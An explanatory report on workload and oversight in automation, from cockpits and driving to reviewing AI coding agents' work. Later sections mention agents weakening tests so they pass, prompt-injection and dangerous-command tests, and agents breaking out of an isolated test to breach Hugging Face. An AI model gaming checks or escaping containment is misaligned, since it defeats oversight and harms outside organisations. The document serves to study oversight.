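Wiener, writing about airliners, used the term "clumsy automation" for automation that reduces work when the operator has little to do and adds work when the operator is busy. Pilots have little to do during the cruise, but shortly before landing, air traffic control may assign a different runway. The pilots then have to type in a new approach and check the route the computer produces while slowing the aircraft, answering the radio and looking out for other traffic.

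Clumsy automation can lower average workload while raising its peak. In a hypothetical five-hour flight, the pilots use 30% of their capacity for the first four and a half hours and 80% for the last half hour. A new flight computer reduces their workload to 15% in the first period and raises it to 95% in the last half hour. Average workload falls from 35% to 23%, but the pilots have almost no spare capacity when they are closest to the ground.

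The bad timing is hard to avoid because automation needs new instructions when plans change, which often happens when a lot is going on. The Air Force office describes the same pattern in take-offs and landings. It also says that automating decisions raises workload and generally works only when people aren't busy. Pilots can switch the computer off and fly the approach by hand, which may well be sensible, but then they get no help when they need it most.

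### The work that is left over

The clerk's formula treats every invoice as equally difficult, but the cases a machine can't handle are usually atypical. The Air Force office calls most automation to date brittle, meaning it works well in the situations its designers planned for and needs a person for everything else.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 invoices are simple and take 50 seconds each by hand, while the other ten have foreign currencies or missing order numbers and take 150 seconds each. The average is still 60 seconds. If software handles all the simple invoices perfectly and returns the rest, the clerk's work on 100 invoices falls from 100 minutes to 25. The firm may respond by giving the clerk four times as many invoices. The clerk then works the same 100 minutes as before, but spends them all on difficult invoices.

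Cases that automation hands back can also require extra people. A 2012 Defense Science Board task force found that American forces had sent unmanned systems to war so quickly that troops often first learned to use them in combat, and that the forces needed additional staff to work around the systems' limits. The task force still thought well-designed autonomy could reduce the load on operators, so it blamed poor design and rushed deployment more than autonomy.

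Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983. Designers often see the operator as unreliable and automate as much of the work as they can, which leaves the operator with whatever the designers don't know how to automate. Nobody chose these remaining tasks to suit a person or to fit together. The clerk might have to look up an exchange rate, phone a supplier about a missing number, restart a jammed scanner and approve a refund. None of these is very hard, but each interrupts the others, and the clerk no longer handles the ordinary invoices that would show what is normal for each supplier.

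Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) summarises Bainbridge's point that automation has unintended consequences that can make people worse at critical tasks. For example, people lose skills they don't practise, yet they have to take over when something unusual happens, which takes more skill than the routine work did. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training that person. A firm that buys software to save money may therefore need to spend more on teaching its clerks to work without it.

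### Unexpected changes of mode

Automation can create work even when it makes no errors. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied what they called automation surprises, in which cockpit automation confused crews by doing something correct but unexpected. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used an AI agent, compares the students' experiences with those of the crews.

Suppose an autopilot is climbing to 10,000 feet and automatically switches to a levelling-off mode shortly before it gets there. At that moment the pilot enters a new altitude of 9,500 feet. In some designs this could cancel the levelling-off, and the aircraft would keep climbing. The pilot has to work out whether the autopilot has failed, they mistyped the new altitude, or this is normal behaviour in a mode they hadn't noticed. Each possibility calls for a different response, and the pilot has to choose one while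 the aircraft is still climbing.

Handling a surprise like this is mostly a matter of diagnosis. Once the pilot knows which button to press, pressing it may take one second. The extra load is therefore hard for others to see. The Air Force office says more generally that automation can shift workload from manual tasks to mental ones, which an observer can't watch.

### False alarms and misses

Some automation only warns people that something may be wrong. Its errors are false alarms, when nothing is wrong, and misses, when it stays silent about a real problem.

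Take the pharmacy machine again, with its 10 faulty boxes in a shift of 1,000. Suppose the hospital adds a camera that sounds an alarm for 9 of the faulty boxes and for 50 of the 990 good ones. The camera classifies about 95% of the boxes correctly, but 50 of its 59 alarms are false. If the technician needs a minute to investigate each alarm, the false ones take up 50 minutes of every shift.

If an engineer raised the camera's threshold so that it sounded only on stronger evidence, it would give fewer false alarms but miss more. For this reason, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) examined threshold and reliability together in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, using a drone simulator in which a person and an automated system looked for military targets at the same time.

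False alarms and misses tend to create different work. After many false alarms, people respond to the alarm more slowly or ignore it, which researchers call lower compliance. After many misses, they stop assuming that no alarm means no problem and go back to checking everything themselves, which researchers call lower reliance. A technician who has to inspect every box again gets very little help from the camera.

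In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared the effects of false alarms and misses on 32 students, who did a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a system. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to lower only reliance. This may be because people can hardly avoid noticing a false alarm but may never find out about a miss.

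Designers should sometimes prefer false alarms to misses. A false alarm takes the pharmacy technician a minute, but a missed box could poison a patient, so it might be reasonable to accept 50 false alarms to catch nine faulty boxes, even though they add 50 minutes of work.

### How reliable does an aid have to be?

In another 2007 paper, Wickens and Dixon combined 20 studies to find how unreliable an aid can be before it is worse than none. The studies compared people's performance with and without diagnostic automation, which tells people whether there is a problem. Aids with a reliability below about 0.70, meaning they were wrong more than about 30% of the time, tended to make people do worse. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, apparently because they then depended on the aid to free their attention for other tasks.

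This result concerns performance, and workload might start to rise at a different level of reliability. The clerk's break-even reliability of 75% is close to 0.70 only because of the numbers used in the example. It would be 25% if a repair took 60 seconds, or 89% if a check took 40 seconds.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) puts the reliability threshold at about 0.75 and warns that people may go on depending on an aid below that level, even when they would do better to ignore it. With a very reliable aid, people usually do better than they would alone but worse than if they accepted everything it told them, so they can also depend too little on a good aid.

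*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* gives an example of underuse. Participants decided whether a signal was present, with help from an aid that had a sensitivity (d′) of 3. If half of all cases contained a signal, such an aid could be right about 93% of the time. Yet participants performed poorly with the aid, close to what the least efficient ways of combining their judgement with the aid's would produce. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently. An aid that passes a threshold of 0.70 or 0.75 may therefore still not help people much.

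Reliability can be hard to measure. A Federal Aviation Administration study looked for an accuracy standard for the software that warns American controllers about conflicts between aircraft. It found that the software's accuracy could be very high or very low depending on how analysts measured it. Similarly, if the pharmacy camera broke and never sounded again, it would be correct for 99% of boxes, because 990 of the 1,000 are good. By that measure it would be more reliable than when it worked. A single reliability threshold can be a rough guide for comparing similar aids, but it isn't a safe basis for deciding whether to buy one.

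### Two experiments that varied how much the machine did

If shortfalls create work, a person responsible for an unreliable machine might find full automation harder than partial automation. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) tested this with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to hold a course, respond to warning lights and gauges, and attack ground targets.

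Hancock automated only the targeting. In the manual trials, the pilots did everything. With partial automation, the computer found and identified each target, but the pilot fired the weapon. With full automation, the computer also fired, and the pilot then had to report how many targets it had destroyed correctly. In each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last of the six targets.

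He predicted that the pilots would report a higher workload under full automation than under partial automation, because they would be responsible for a weapon without controlling it. But their ratings of time load, mental effort and stress didn't differ reliably between any of the conditions, and their mood didn't change reliably over the session.

This is weak evidence against the prediction. An experiment in which 12 people each experience every condition is likely to detect a difference only if it is large, about 0.9 standard deviations. The pilots also found the tasks easy, and a wrong weapon choice in a simulator can't hurt anyone. Hancock suggests that the automated trials may have seemed more demanding because they lasted six minutes and the manual ones only four, which could have hidden a benefit of automation. That difference in length can't explain why full and partial automation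 felt alike, since both lasted six minutes.

Full automation seems to have slowed the pilots' responses to the lights and gauges, which took 3.81 seconds under full automation and 3.28 under partial automation. Hancock thinks the pilots kept their attention on the centre of the display to watch what the computer was doing with the weapons. He also reports that they held their course more accurately when the computer helped with targeting, although the average errors in his paper were lower in manual trials (1.19) than in automated ones (1.37).

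A more recent experiment, *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), found large differences in workload. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs, each with a robot in a simulated kitchen, and each pair had 10 minutes to bring the right food and drink to the table. They gave commands by looking at places or objects on a screen and by imagining movements, which software tried to decode from scalp electrodes. In tests, the software chose correctly between two options 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

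| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user did | Steered the robot, picked objects and chose actions | Picked a destination, picked objects and chose actions | Chose a food or drink |
| After the robot failed to pick up or place something | The user repeated the commands | The robot tried once more, then the user repeated the commands | The robot kept trying |
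| Average time giving commands | 249.5 seconds | 142.9 seconds | 17.1 seconds |
| Successful sessions out of 15 | 2 | 12 | 10 |

NASA-TLX workload scores were much lower under full automation than under shared autonomy or assisted teleoperation. Scores for the latter two didn't differ reliably, even though users spent 43% less time giving commands under shared autonomy. The robot had taken over the driving and left users with the imagined movements, which they described as especially tiring. This looks like one of Bainbridge's leftover tasks, although the experiment didn't test that explanation separately.

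The second row of the table may explain much of the result. Under full automation, a robot that failed to pick up a pot tried again by itself, so the failure created no work for the user. Five of the 15 sessions still failed, and none of them ran out of time, so users must have received the wrong food or drink. Workload can be low even when errors are common if the user doesn't have to correct them. The wrong lunch on a screen mattered little to a healthy volunteer, but a person who depended on the robot would have to order again or eat the wrong meal.

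Douglas and colleagues warn against treating this as a general comparison of levels of autonomy. Their fully automated version relied on the decoder to choose the meal, while the shared version first used an eye tracker to select the object. If full automation had also used the eye tracker, its success rate might have been higher.

### Frustration when demands fall

Three of the six NASA-TLX scales measure the demands on a person, according to *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*. The other three, including frustration, concern how the person deals with the task. A machine could therefore reduce the demands and still leave its operator more frustrated.

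De Winter and colleagues found this in two experiments. Twenty-four people drove through a town in a desktop simulator, and another 27 in a more realistic one. Each person drove by hand and with three kinds of automation, and had to step in about once every three minutes. In the first experiment, drivers were reliably more frustrated when the automation controlled both speed and steering, either at junctions or throughout, than when they drove by hand. In the second, automating both was more frustrating than automating steering alone. Across the two experiments, most people reported less physical demand but more frustration with the most automated car than with manual driving.

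The drivers' comments suggest that broken expectations were part of the reason. Eighteen of the 24 people in the first experiment said that they didn't trust the system that took over at junctions, or that it made them irritated or uncertain. Only one called it helpful. Everyone had been warned that the automation could fail at any time, but drivers couldn't predict from a general warning which red light the car would miss.

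Failures alone can't explain the result, however. A third system, which steered at junctions and left speed to the driver, also failed at two of the 12 junctions, yet people didn't find it reliably more frustrating than driving by hand. Ten of them hadn't noticed it doing anything. When it failed, the car might slowly drift out of its lane, whereas when the systems that controlled speed failed, the car would go through a red light unless the driver braked. Ten drivers ran at least one red light with the system that worked only at junctions and eight did so with the most automated car, compared with four driving by hand. People probably mind a failure more when they notice it and could get hurt.

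The drivers' lack of control may also have contributed. They couldn't override the automation, which switched itself on and off at fixed points along the route. Some pressed the brake or turned the wheel while it was on, although this had no effect. *Assistant or Actor?* describes research by Adam and colleagues suggesting that people feel more in control and more satisfied when they start the delegation themselves. When the system starts it, they may react against the loss of choice, a response psychologists call reactance.

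Responsibility without authority is a closely related problem. These drivers had to avoid a crash but couldn't choose when to take over. It seems very plausible that this would be frustrating, but the experiment didn't separate its effect from that of the failures. Hancock's experiment did test responsibility without authority, but his workload questionnaire had no frustration scale, so his result doesn't show whether it causes frustration either.

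The direct evidence is therefore thin. De Winter and his co-authors didn't test the same automation without failures, so some of the frustration could have come from sitting in a car that chose its own speed. The frustration score also doesn't distinguish annoyance from stress, and in the second experiment 12 people said that automatic speed control made them stressed or uneasy. Many other experiments don't show the effect on frustration, because the researchers report only an overall workload score. For example, *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* describes experiments in which a robot gave people a deliberately wrong cue, but it reports only the average of all six workload scales.

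There is also evidence that automation can reduce frustration. In *Comparative Analysis of Automated Cloud-Based Mapping and Manual 3D Modeling*, 48 people prepared material for indoor navigation both by hand and with an automated method. Their average NASA-TLX workload score was 62.97 by hand and 43.25 with automation, and their average frustration was also lower with automation. People may tolerate more faults in automation when they dislike the job it replaces. Building a 3D model by hand is slow, whereas most drivers can stop at a red light without much trouble.

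## Do the same problems arise when people supervise AI agents?

Most of the evidence about supervising AI agents comes from programmers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that software engineering made up nearly half of all agent actions on the company's public interface. Programmers who supervise agents report some of the same troubles as pilots and drivers, especially tiredness and shallow checking. But their agents often need help, and programmers usually have time to think before they respond, so the findings about autopilots only partly apply.

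### Handing a task to an agent

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges tax twice, and a developer gives the problem to a coding agent. The developer tells the agent to find the cause and fix it, and sets its permissions. The agent may read all of the shop's code, edit the payment files and run tests, but it may not touch the live shop. It then works through the files, makes a change, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. If the permissions don't cover a step, such as installing a new software package, the agent stops and asks for approval. When the fix is ready, the developer submits it as a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code, and a colleague reviews it.

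This gives the agent two supervisors, the developer and the colleague, who sees only the result. The developer is in the loop when answering an approval request, and on the loop when the agent runs freely but the developer can interrupt it.

The colleague is in much the same position as a pilot who watches a computer choose a detour. A reviewer can read a finished fix without working out what else might have caused the double charge, and so may understand each line without knowing whether the approach is right. With AI-written code, the author may not know either. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), 49% of developers said that code authors were unable to explain or justify a change more often than before AI tools, and 26% said less often.

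An agent's faults can also be rare enough to discourage checking, at least on small tasks. A reviewer who has approved 50 good fixes in a row has the same reason to relax as a pilot whose fuel gauges have always shown normal readings.

The faults are different, though. A pharmacy technician knows what a wrongly filled box looks like, and a pilot knows what altitude the autopilot should hold, but nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent could fix a tax error badly. The agent might correct the checkout page and leave the invoices wrong, or make a failing test pass by weakening the test. Such a change can run without errors and look competent. One reviewer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed described a fix that solved the reported problem but broke how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed the damage only after accepting the fix.

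Reviewers also can't rely as much on who submitted a change to decide how closely to read it. They used to read a careful colleague's code lightly and a beginner's closely, but now they often can't tell how much of a change the colleague wrote or even read. One interviewee said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's.

Supervising an AI agent is in some ways easier than supervising an autopilot. A reviewer can take a break, reread the code and run it, and the team can usually undo a bad change. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, although the estimate relies on Claude's own classifications. An agent can also stop and ask what the developer meant, which the autopilot with the fuel imbalance didn't do. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification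 more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, though it may not have asked at the right moments.

### Does delegating the work save time?

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools in the first half of 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). In the trial, 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Before starting, they expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

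On the tasks with AI, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of what the AI produced, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. This rejection rate of more than 56% is far above the 25% at which the accounts clerk's software stopped saving time, but the clerk's threshold doesn't apply directly because a developer can often discard a bad suggestion quickly.

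The trial measured time, not workload, and workload may have fallen even though the tasks took longer. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using the main tool after the study. If the work felt easier, that might help explain why they thought it had gone faster. However, Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that trading speed for ease caused the delay. If workload did fall, that would be the reverse of the Tesla owners' experience on Dutch motorways, where supervising seems to have been harder than it felt.

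These results are from early 2025, and the tools have improved a great deal since. METR (2026) published a follow-up in February with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new developers finished 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero.

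METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. The trial therefore lacked the tasks on which AI would probably have helped most, so METR thinks the true gain was larger. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. The same problem affects any attempt to measure how much time supervision takes.

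People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. Value isn't the same as speed, but METR suspects the answers are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

AI agents still often need human help on long tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of those tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet more than half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving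 AI*. This is a company's account of its own product, and the figure excludes failed tasks. An intervention could be anything from answering a quick question to rescuing the project.

Still, an agent that needs help on every second task needs it far more often than an autopilot, which is hard to supervise because it so rarely fails. The agent's supervisor gets regular practice and has little reason to assume that all is well. Interruptions are more likely to be the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing while multiple agents work on separate pieces. If a researcher runs five agents, and each has an even and independent chance of needing help during the day, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The researcher can't know which one will need help or when, and must remember what each was doing.

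### When output grows faster than review

An agent can save its user time and still create work for the people who review the result. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and the researchers had its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

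The company reached its target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
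| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Since the total number of changes also roughly tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. People commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, but their comments covered a much smaller share of the code. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many without comment.

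A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have been paying attention. The change may have been simple, or an AI reviewer may already have caught the problems. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance. Reviewers evidently scrutinized at least some of them, although some of the extra time was probably spent in a queue.

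The lighter review didn't cause any obvious damage either. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain in two years. If the faults are few and easy to undo, checking less could be sensible, as it is for anyone supervising a reliable machine.

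The doubling may not be typical. The company was unusually keen on AI, and developers chose when to start using it. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use itself multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, after allowing for company-wide changes.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI, a software vendor, that suggest a similar bottleneck among more than 10,000 developers. Teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91%. Bugs also rose by 9%, whereas quality held steady at the other company. A vendor's comparison of teams that chose to use AI heavily is weaker evidence than following the same developers over time.

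### Are the reviewers more tired?

Researchers have rarely measured the workload of people who supervise AI agents. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies of people working with AI and found that they most often studied performance, followed by trust. Company records don't fill this gap, because they can show that a reviewer approved 40 changes but not whether the work was exhausting.

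The most direct evidence is the survey by Newman and colleagues, who interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then collected answers from 2,590. The questions about fatigue went to 322 people who had worked as developers before AI-written code became common:

- 56% agreed that code review left them more mentally drained than before, and 24% disagreed.
- 53% agreed that they had less patience and focus for it, and 19% disagreed.

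Asked a related question, 47% said they now fell short of their desired thoroughness more often than before, while 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee, whose employer wanted people to stay fully in control, "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

These findings are self-reported and rely on people remembering how tired they were a year or more earlier. Nobody completed the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire or did a second task to measure spare capacity. Only 9% of those invited gave usable answers, and developers who were fed up with reviewing AI code may have been more likely to respond. The survey therefore shows that many reviewers feel more drained, but not how common the feeling is elsewhere.

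It also can't separate the strain of checking a machine's work from the strain of having more work. Developers said by 56% to 22% that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 60% said they saw oversized changes more often. Doubling the amount of human-written code might exhaust reviewers too. A better test would give reviewers equal numbers of unlabeled human-written and AI-written changes, with the same number of hidden faults in each group, and measure their workload on both.

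Some of the frustration seems to come from other people not checking their agents' work, a problem that an accounts clerk fixing a wrong entry doesn't have. Interviewees described colleagues who submitted code they hadn't read and passed the reviewer's comments straight to their agents. One felt that this left "zero responsibility on the authors". Another no longer felt like a mentor and called himself "just a pass through back to these LLMs", the language models that run the agents.

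But most of the interviewees were among the company's busiest reviewers, and the wider survey was less gloomy. In that survey, 31% said that authors disrespected their time less often than before, while 22% said it happened more often. Pull requests were also less likely to lack needed context. Developers said, by 71% to 14%, that their reviews had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent. This may have made the work more interesting for some, since many programmers would rather discuss a design than look for missing brackets, though it is also partly Bainbridge's problem of people being left with the tasks that remain after automation.

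Handing some of the review to AI is the obvious remedy, and 82% of respondents had tried it. Most thought it improved the quality (78%) and speed (68%) of their reviews. Yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues think this is probably because heavy review loads drive people to adopt AI. That is plausible, but the METR trial is reason for some caution about the belief that AI makes review faster.

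An AI reviewer may also miss the same faults that an AI author tends to make. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for this. Let b be the chance that the author introduces a flaw in a given situation, and t the chance that the reviewer misses it. Averaged over all situations, the share of cases in which a flaw gets past both is

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average and the covariance, Cov, is positive if the situations that trip up the author also tend to trip up the reviewer. Suppose an agent introduces a flaw in 5% of changes and a reviewing model misses 20% of flaws that somebody else planted. If their mistakes were unrelated, 1% of changes would carry an undetected flaw. If the reviewer misses 60% of the agent's own flaws, the figure is 3%.

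Ghanem hypothesizes that models from the same source fail together at writing, defending and testing software, though he cites experiments on pairs of AI-written programs that point that way. People aren't automatically independent either, because a developer who reads the AI's verdict before looking at the code may miss the same problems it did. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 57% used AI comments to understand a change or guide their attention.

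### Approval requests and routine assent

A developer who approves an agent's actions one at a time may see the same kind of request dozens of times a day, nearly always for something harmless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a careful reading takes 20 seconds, the developer would spend more than five and a half hours reading for each dangerous request. Glancing at each request for two seconds would cut that to about 33 minutes and lead to the same result 999 times out of 1,000.

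Approving a request after a glance is reasonable if the worst outcome is an hour's lost work, but reckless if it is a wiped customer database. People form the habit on harmless requests, and a dangerous one appears in the same kind of box with the same button. Security specialists call this approval or confirmation fatigue, although the person needn't feel tired. Similarly, in the 1993 flight simulation, people whose automation behaved consistently soon checked it less.

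According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, users approve 93% of agents' permission requests. That doesn't show that users are careless, because they should approve harmless requests. Researchers have to deliberately include a harmful request to find out whether users are reading what they approve.

Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic says that its auto mode, in which software screens the agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve each one, would have blocked 89% of these commands.

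Anthropic published the result while making auto mode the default for most of its plans, so it had an interest in the comparison. Paid testers may also care less about damage than developers working on their own code. A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a filter that blocked every command would score 100%. Even so, if careful developers were three times as likely to refuse as these testers, more than half would still have let the command through. Willison, a programmer who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests but points out that it would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

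Users were moving in this direction before the default changed. In Anthropic's records, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from starting to stopping.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving every action.

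That may well be right, but the interruptions don't prove it. A developer who approves each action can stop a bad one by clicking "no", which doesn't count as an interruption. With approval requests switched off, the developer has to interrupt to stop the same action. So the interruption rate could rise even if the developer caught fewer mistakes. Many interruptions also weren't about mistakes. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves. To measure attention, researchers would need to know what share of the agent's errors the user stopped.

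Most turns are too short for attention to fade as it did for Mackworth's observers; the median lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest one in 1,000 turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Few people would stare at a screen for that long, so people probably supervise long tasks by glancing at them occasionally and reviewing the work at the end.

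People also supervised agents less closely on harder tasks. On Anthropic's public interface, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, even though longer tasks give the agent more chances to go wrong.

### Setting the limits in advance

Fewer approval requests mean fewer interruptions, but somebody must decide beforehand what the agent may do. Instead of answering "May I install this package?", the developer with the tax problem has to decide which packages are acceptable, which files are off limits and what the agent should do if a test needs real customer data. Drawing this delegation envelope takes thought at the start, when the developer knows least about what the task will involve, and the developer may not notice a forgotten limit until the agent crosses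 it.

It isn't clear that this reduces the total burden. Setting one limit that covers a thousand similar actions takes less effort than answering a thousand requests, but for a one-off task it may be quicker to watch the agent. None of the trials or surveys above measured how long people spend setting permissions or how tiring they find it.

The limits also have to work when an agent reads web pages or other people's code in which an attacker has hidden instructions, known as prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned an outside company to test 72 such scenarios in 720 attempts, and none succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. If the attempts were all independent, the usual rule of thumb for trials with no successful attacks would put the true success rate below about 0.4%. But repeated attempts at the same scenario aren't independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that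 upper limit to about 4%. Real attackers would also keep inventing new scenarios. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

Writing a limit down doesn't enforce it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported.

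The OpenAI case also shows how little a human observer could have followed. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack lasted three days, but one person would have needed about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to look at each message and file for ten seconds.

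## What makes delegated work easier to supervise?

Nobody can supervise agents by reading 70,000 messages, and few people can watch a reliable machine for an hour without missing something. Designers have therefore tried to give supervisors less to watch or to make faults easier to notice and correct.

Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter (2018), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, sorted these ideas into six groups. They then searched for research on keeping people attentive or engaged in supervisory control. Three raters judged which kinds of remedy each of 34 publications recommended, and many recommended more than one.

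| Remedy | Example | Share of publications |
|---|---|---|
| Support the person's thinking | Show clearly what the automation is doing | About 70% or more |
| Use information from the task and surroundings | Show how fast the gap to the car ahead is closing | About 70% or more |
| Reduce the amount of supervising | Hand control back to the driver at set times | About 50% |
| Train, select or reward people | Practise with the system in a simulator | About 50% |
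| Change how the role feels | Help in the background while drivers feel fully in charge | Under about 20% |
| Avoid the supervisory role | Build cars that either need a driver or don't | Under about 5% |

Having nobody supervise is the least recommended remedy in the survey by Cabrall and colleagues, although it is the only one that removes the problem completely. They think the low ranking is probably due to their search method, because a search for ways to keep supervisors attentive is unlikely to find papers arguing that nobody should have to supervise. After analysing videos of people using Tesla's Autopilot on real roads, Victoria Banks and colleagues suggested that people should either drive or have no part in controlling the car. Ford and Waymo had also chosen to skip cars that need constant supervision. A company that takes this approach has to wait until its machine can work without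 supervision.

The percentages are rough because the three raters, all members of the research team, agreed on the main remedy for only six of the 34 publications, though at least two of them agreed on 27. Only two of the publications were about cars. The survey also counts researchers' recommendations, which may differ from what works.

### Clear limits and named plans

A supervisor can't easily tell whether a machine is exceeding its limits unless someone has stated them precisely. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), from the US research organisation MITRE, sets out requirements that would help. Operators should be able to enter enough constraints to describe what they need, and the machine should report when its abilities don't match the task and recognise when it should ask for help. These are design requirements drawn from earlier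 research, so they don't show how much difference each one makes.

A machine can also show that it is approaching a limit. Cabrall and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Seppelt and Lee that found benefits from continuously displaying the limits of adaptive cruise control, using measures such as the time left before a collision. A continuous display lets the driver see a problem developing, whereas an alarm may come when there is little time left to react. But a machine can report only the limits it can detect. If a car mistakes a line of tar for a lane marking, it may follow the tar without warning the driver.

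Entering precise limits takes time, which operators often lack when plans change. In papers published from 2001 onwards, Christopher Miller, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a delegation interface to address this problem. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a research review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the approach. One version, Playbook, works like a sports team's set moves. The operator calls up a named plan that already specifies what each person and machine will do, then fills in details such as times and places. The software checks whether there is enough fuel, warns the operator about anything that would make the plan fail, and makes small adjustments along the way.

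In a 2005 experiment by Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues, people controlling unmanned vehicles succeeded more often and finished sooner with the Playbook interface than with one that offered only one level of control. The advantage shrank as they controlled more vehicles at once, which is disappointing because supervising many machines is a major reason to delegate. The people who proposed Playbook also helped to test it. In a later evaluation by Gloria Calhoun and colleagues, pilots and non-pilots found a similar interface easy to use, but that study collected opinions and didn't measure performance.

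Somebody has to write the plans in advance, so they work best for recurring jobs. A software team could define a plan called "update a package" that lets an agent edit certain files and run the tests but not publish the result. An unusual fault would still need a new instruction.

### Machines that people can see, predict and redirect

Even with clear limits, a supervisor needs to know what the machine is doing inside them. McDermott and colleagues describe three qualities that help:

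- observability: people can see what the machine is doing, how far it has got and what its recommendations are based on
- predictability: people can see what it intends to do next and where the current course will lead
- directability: people can easily change its priorities, redirect it, stop it or take over

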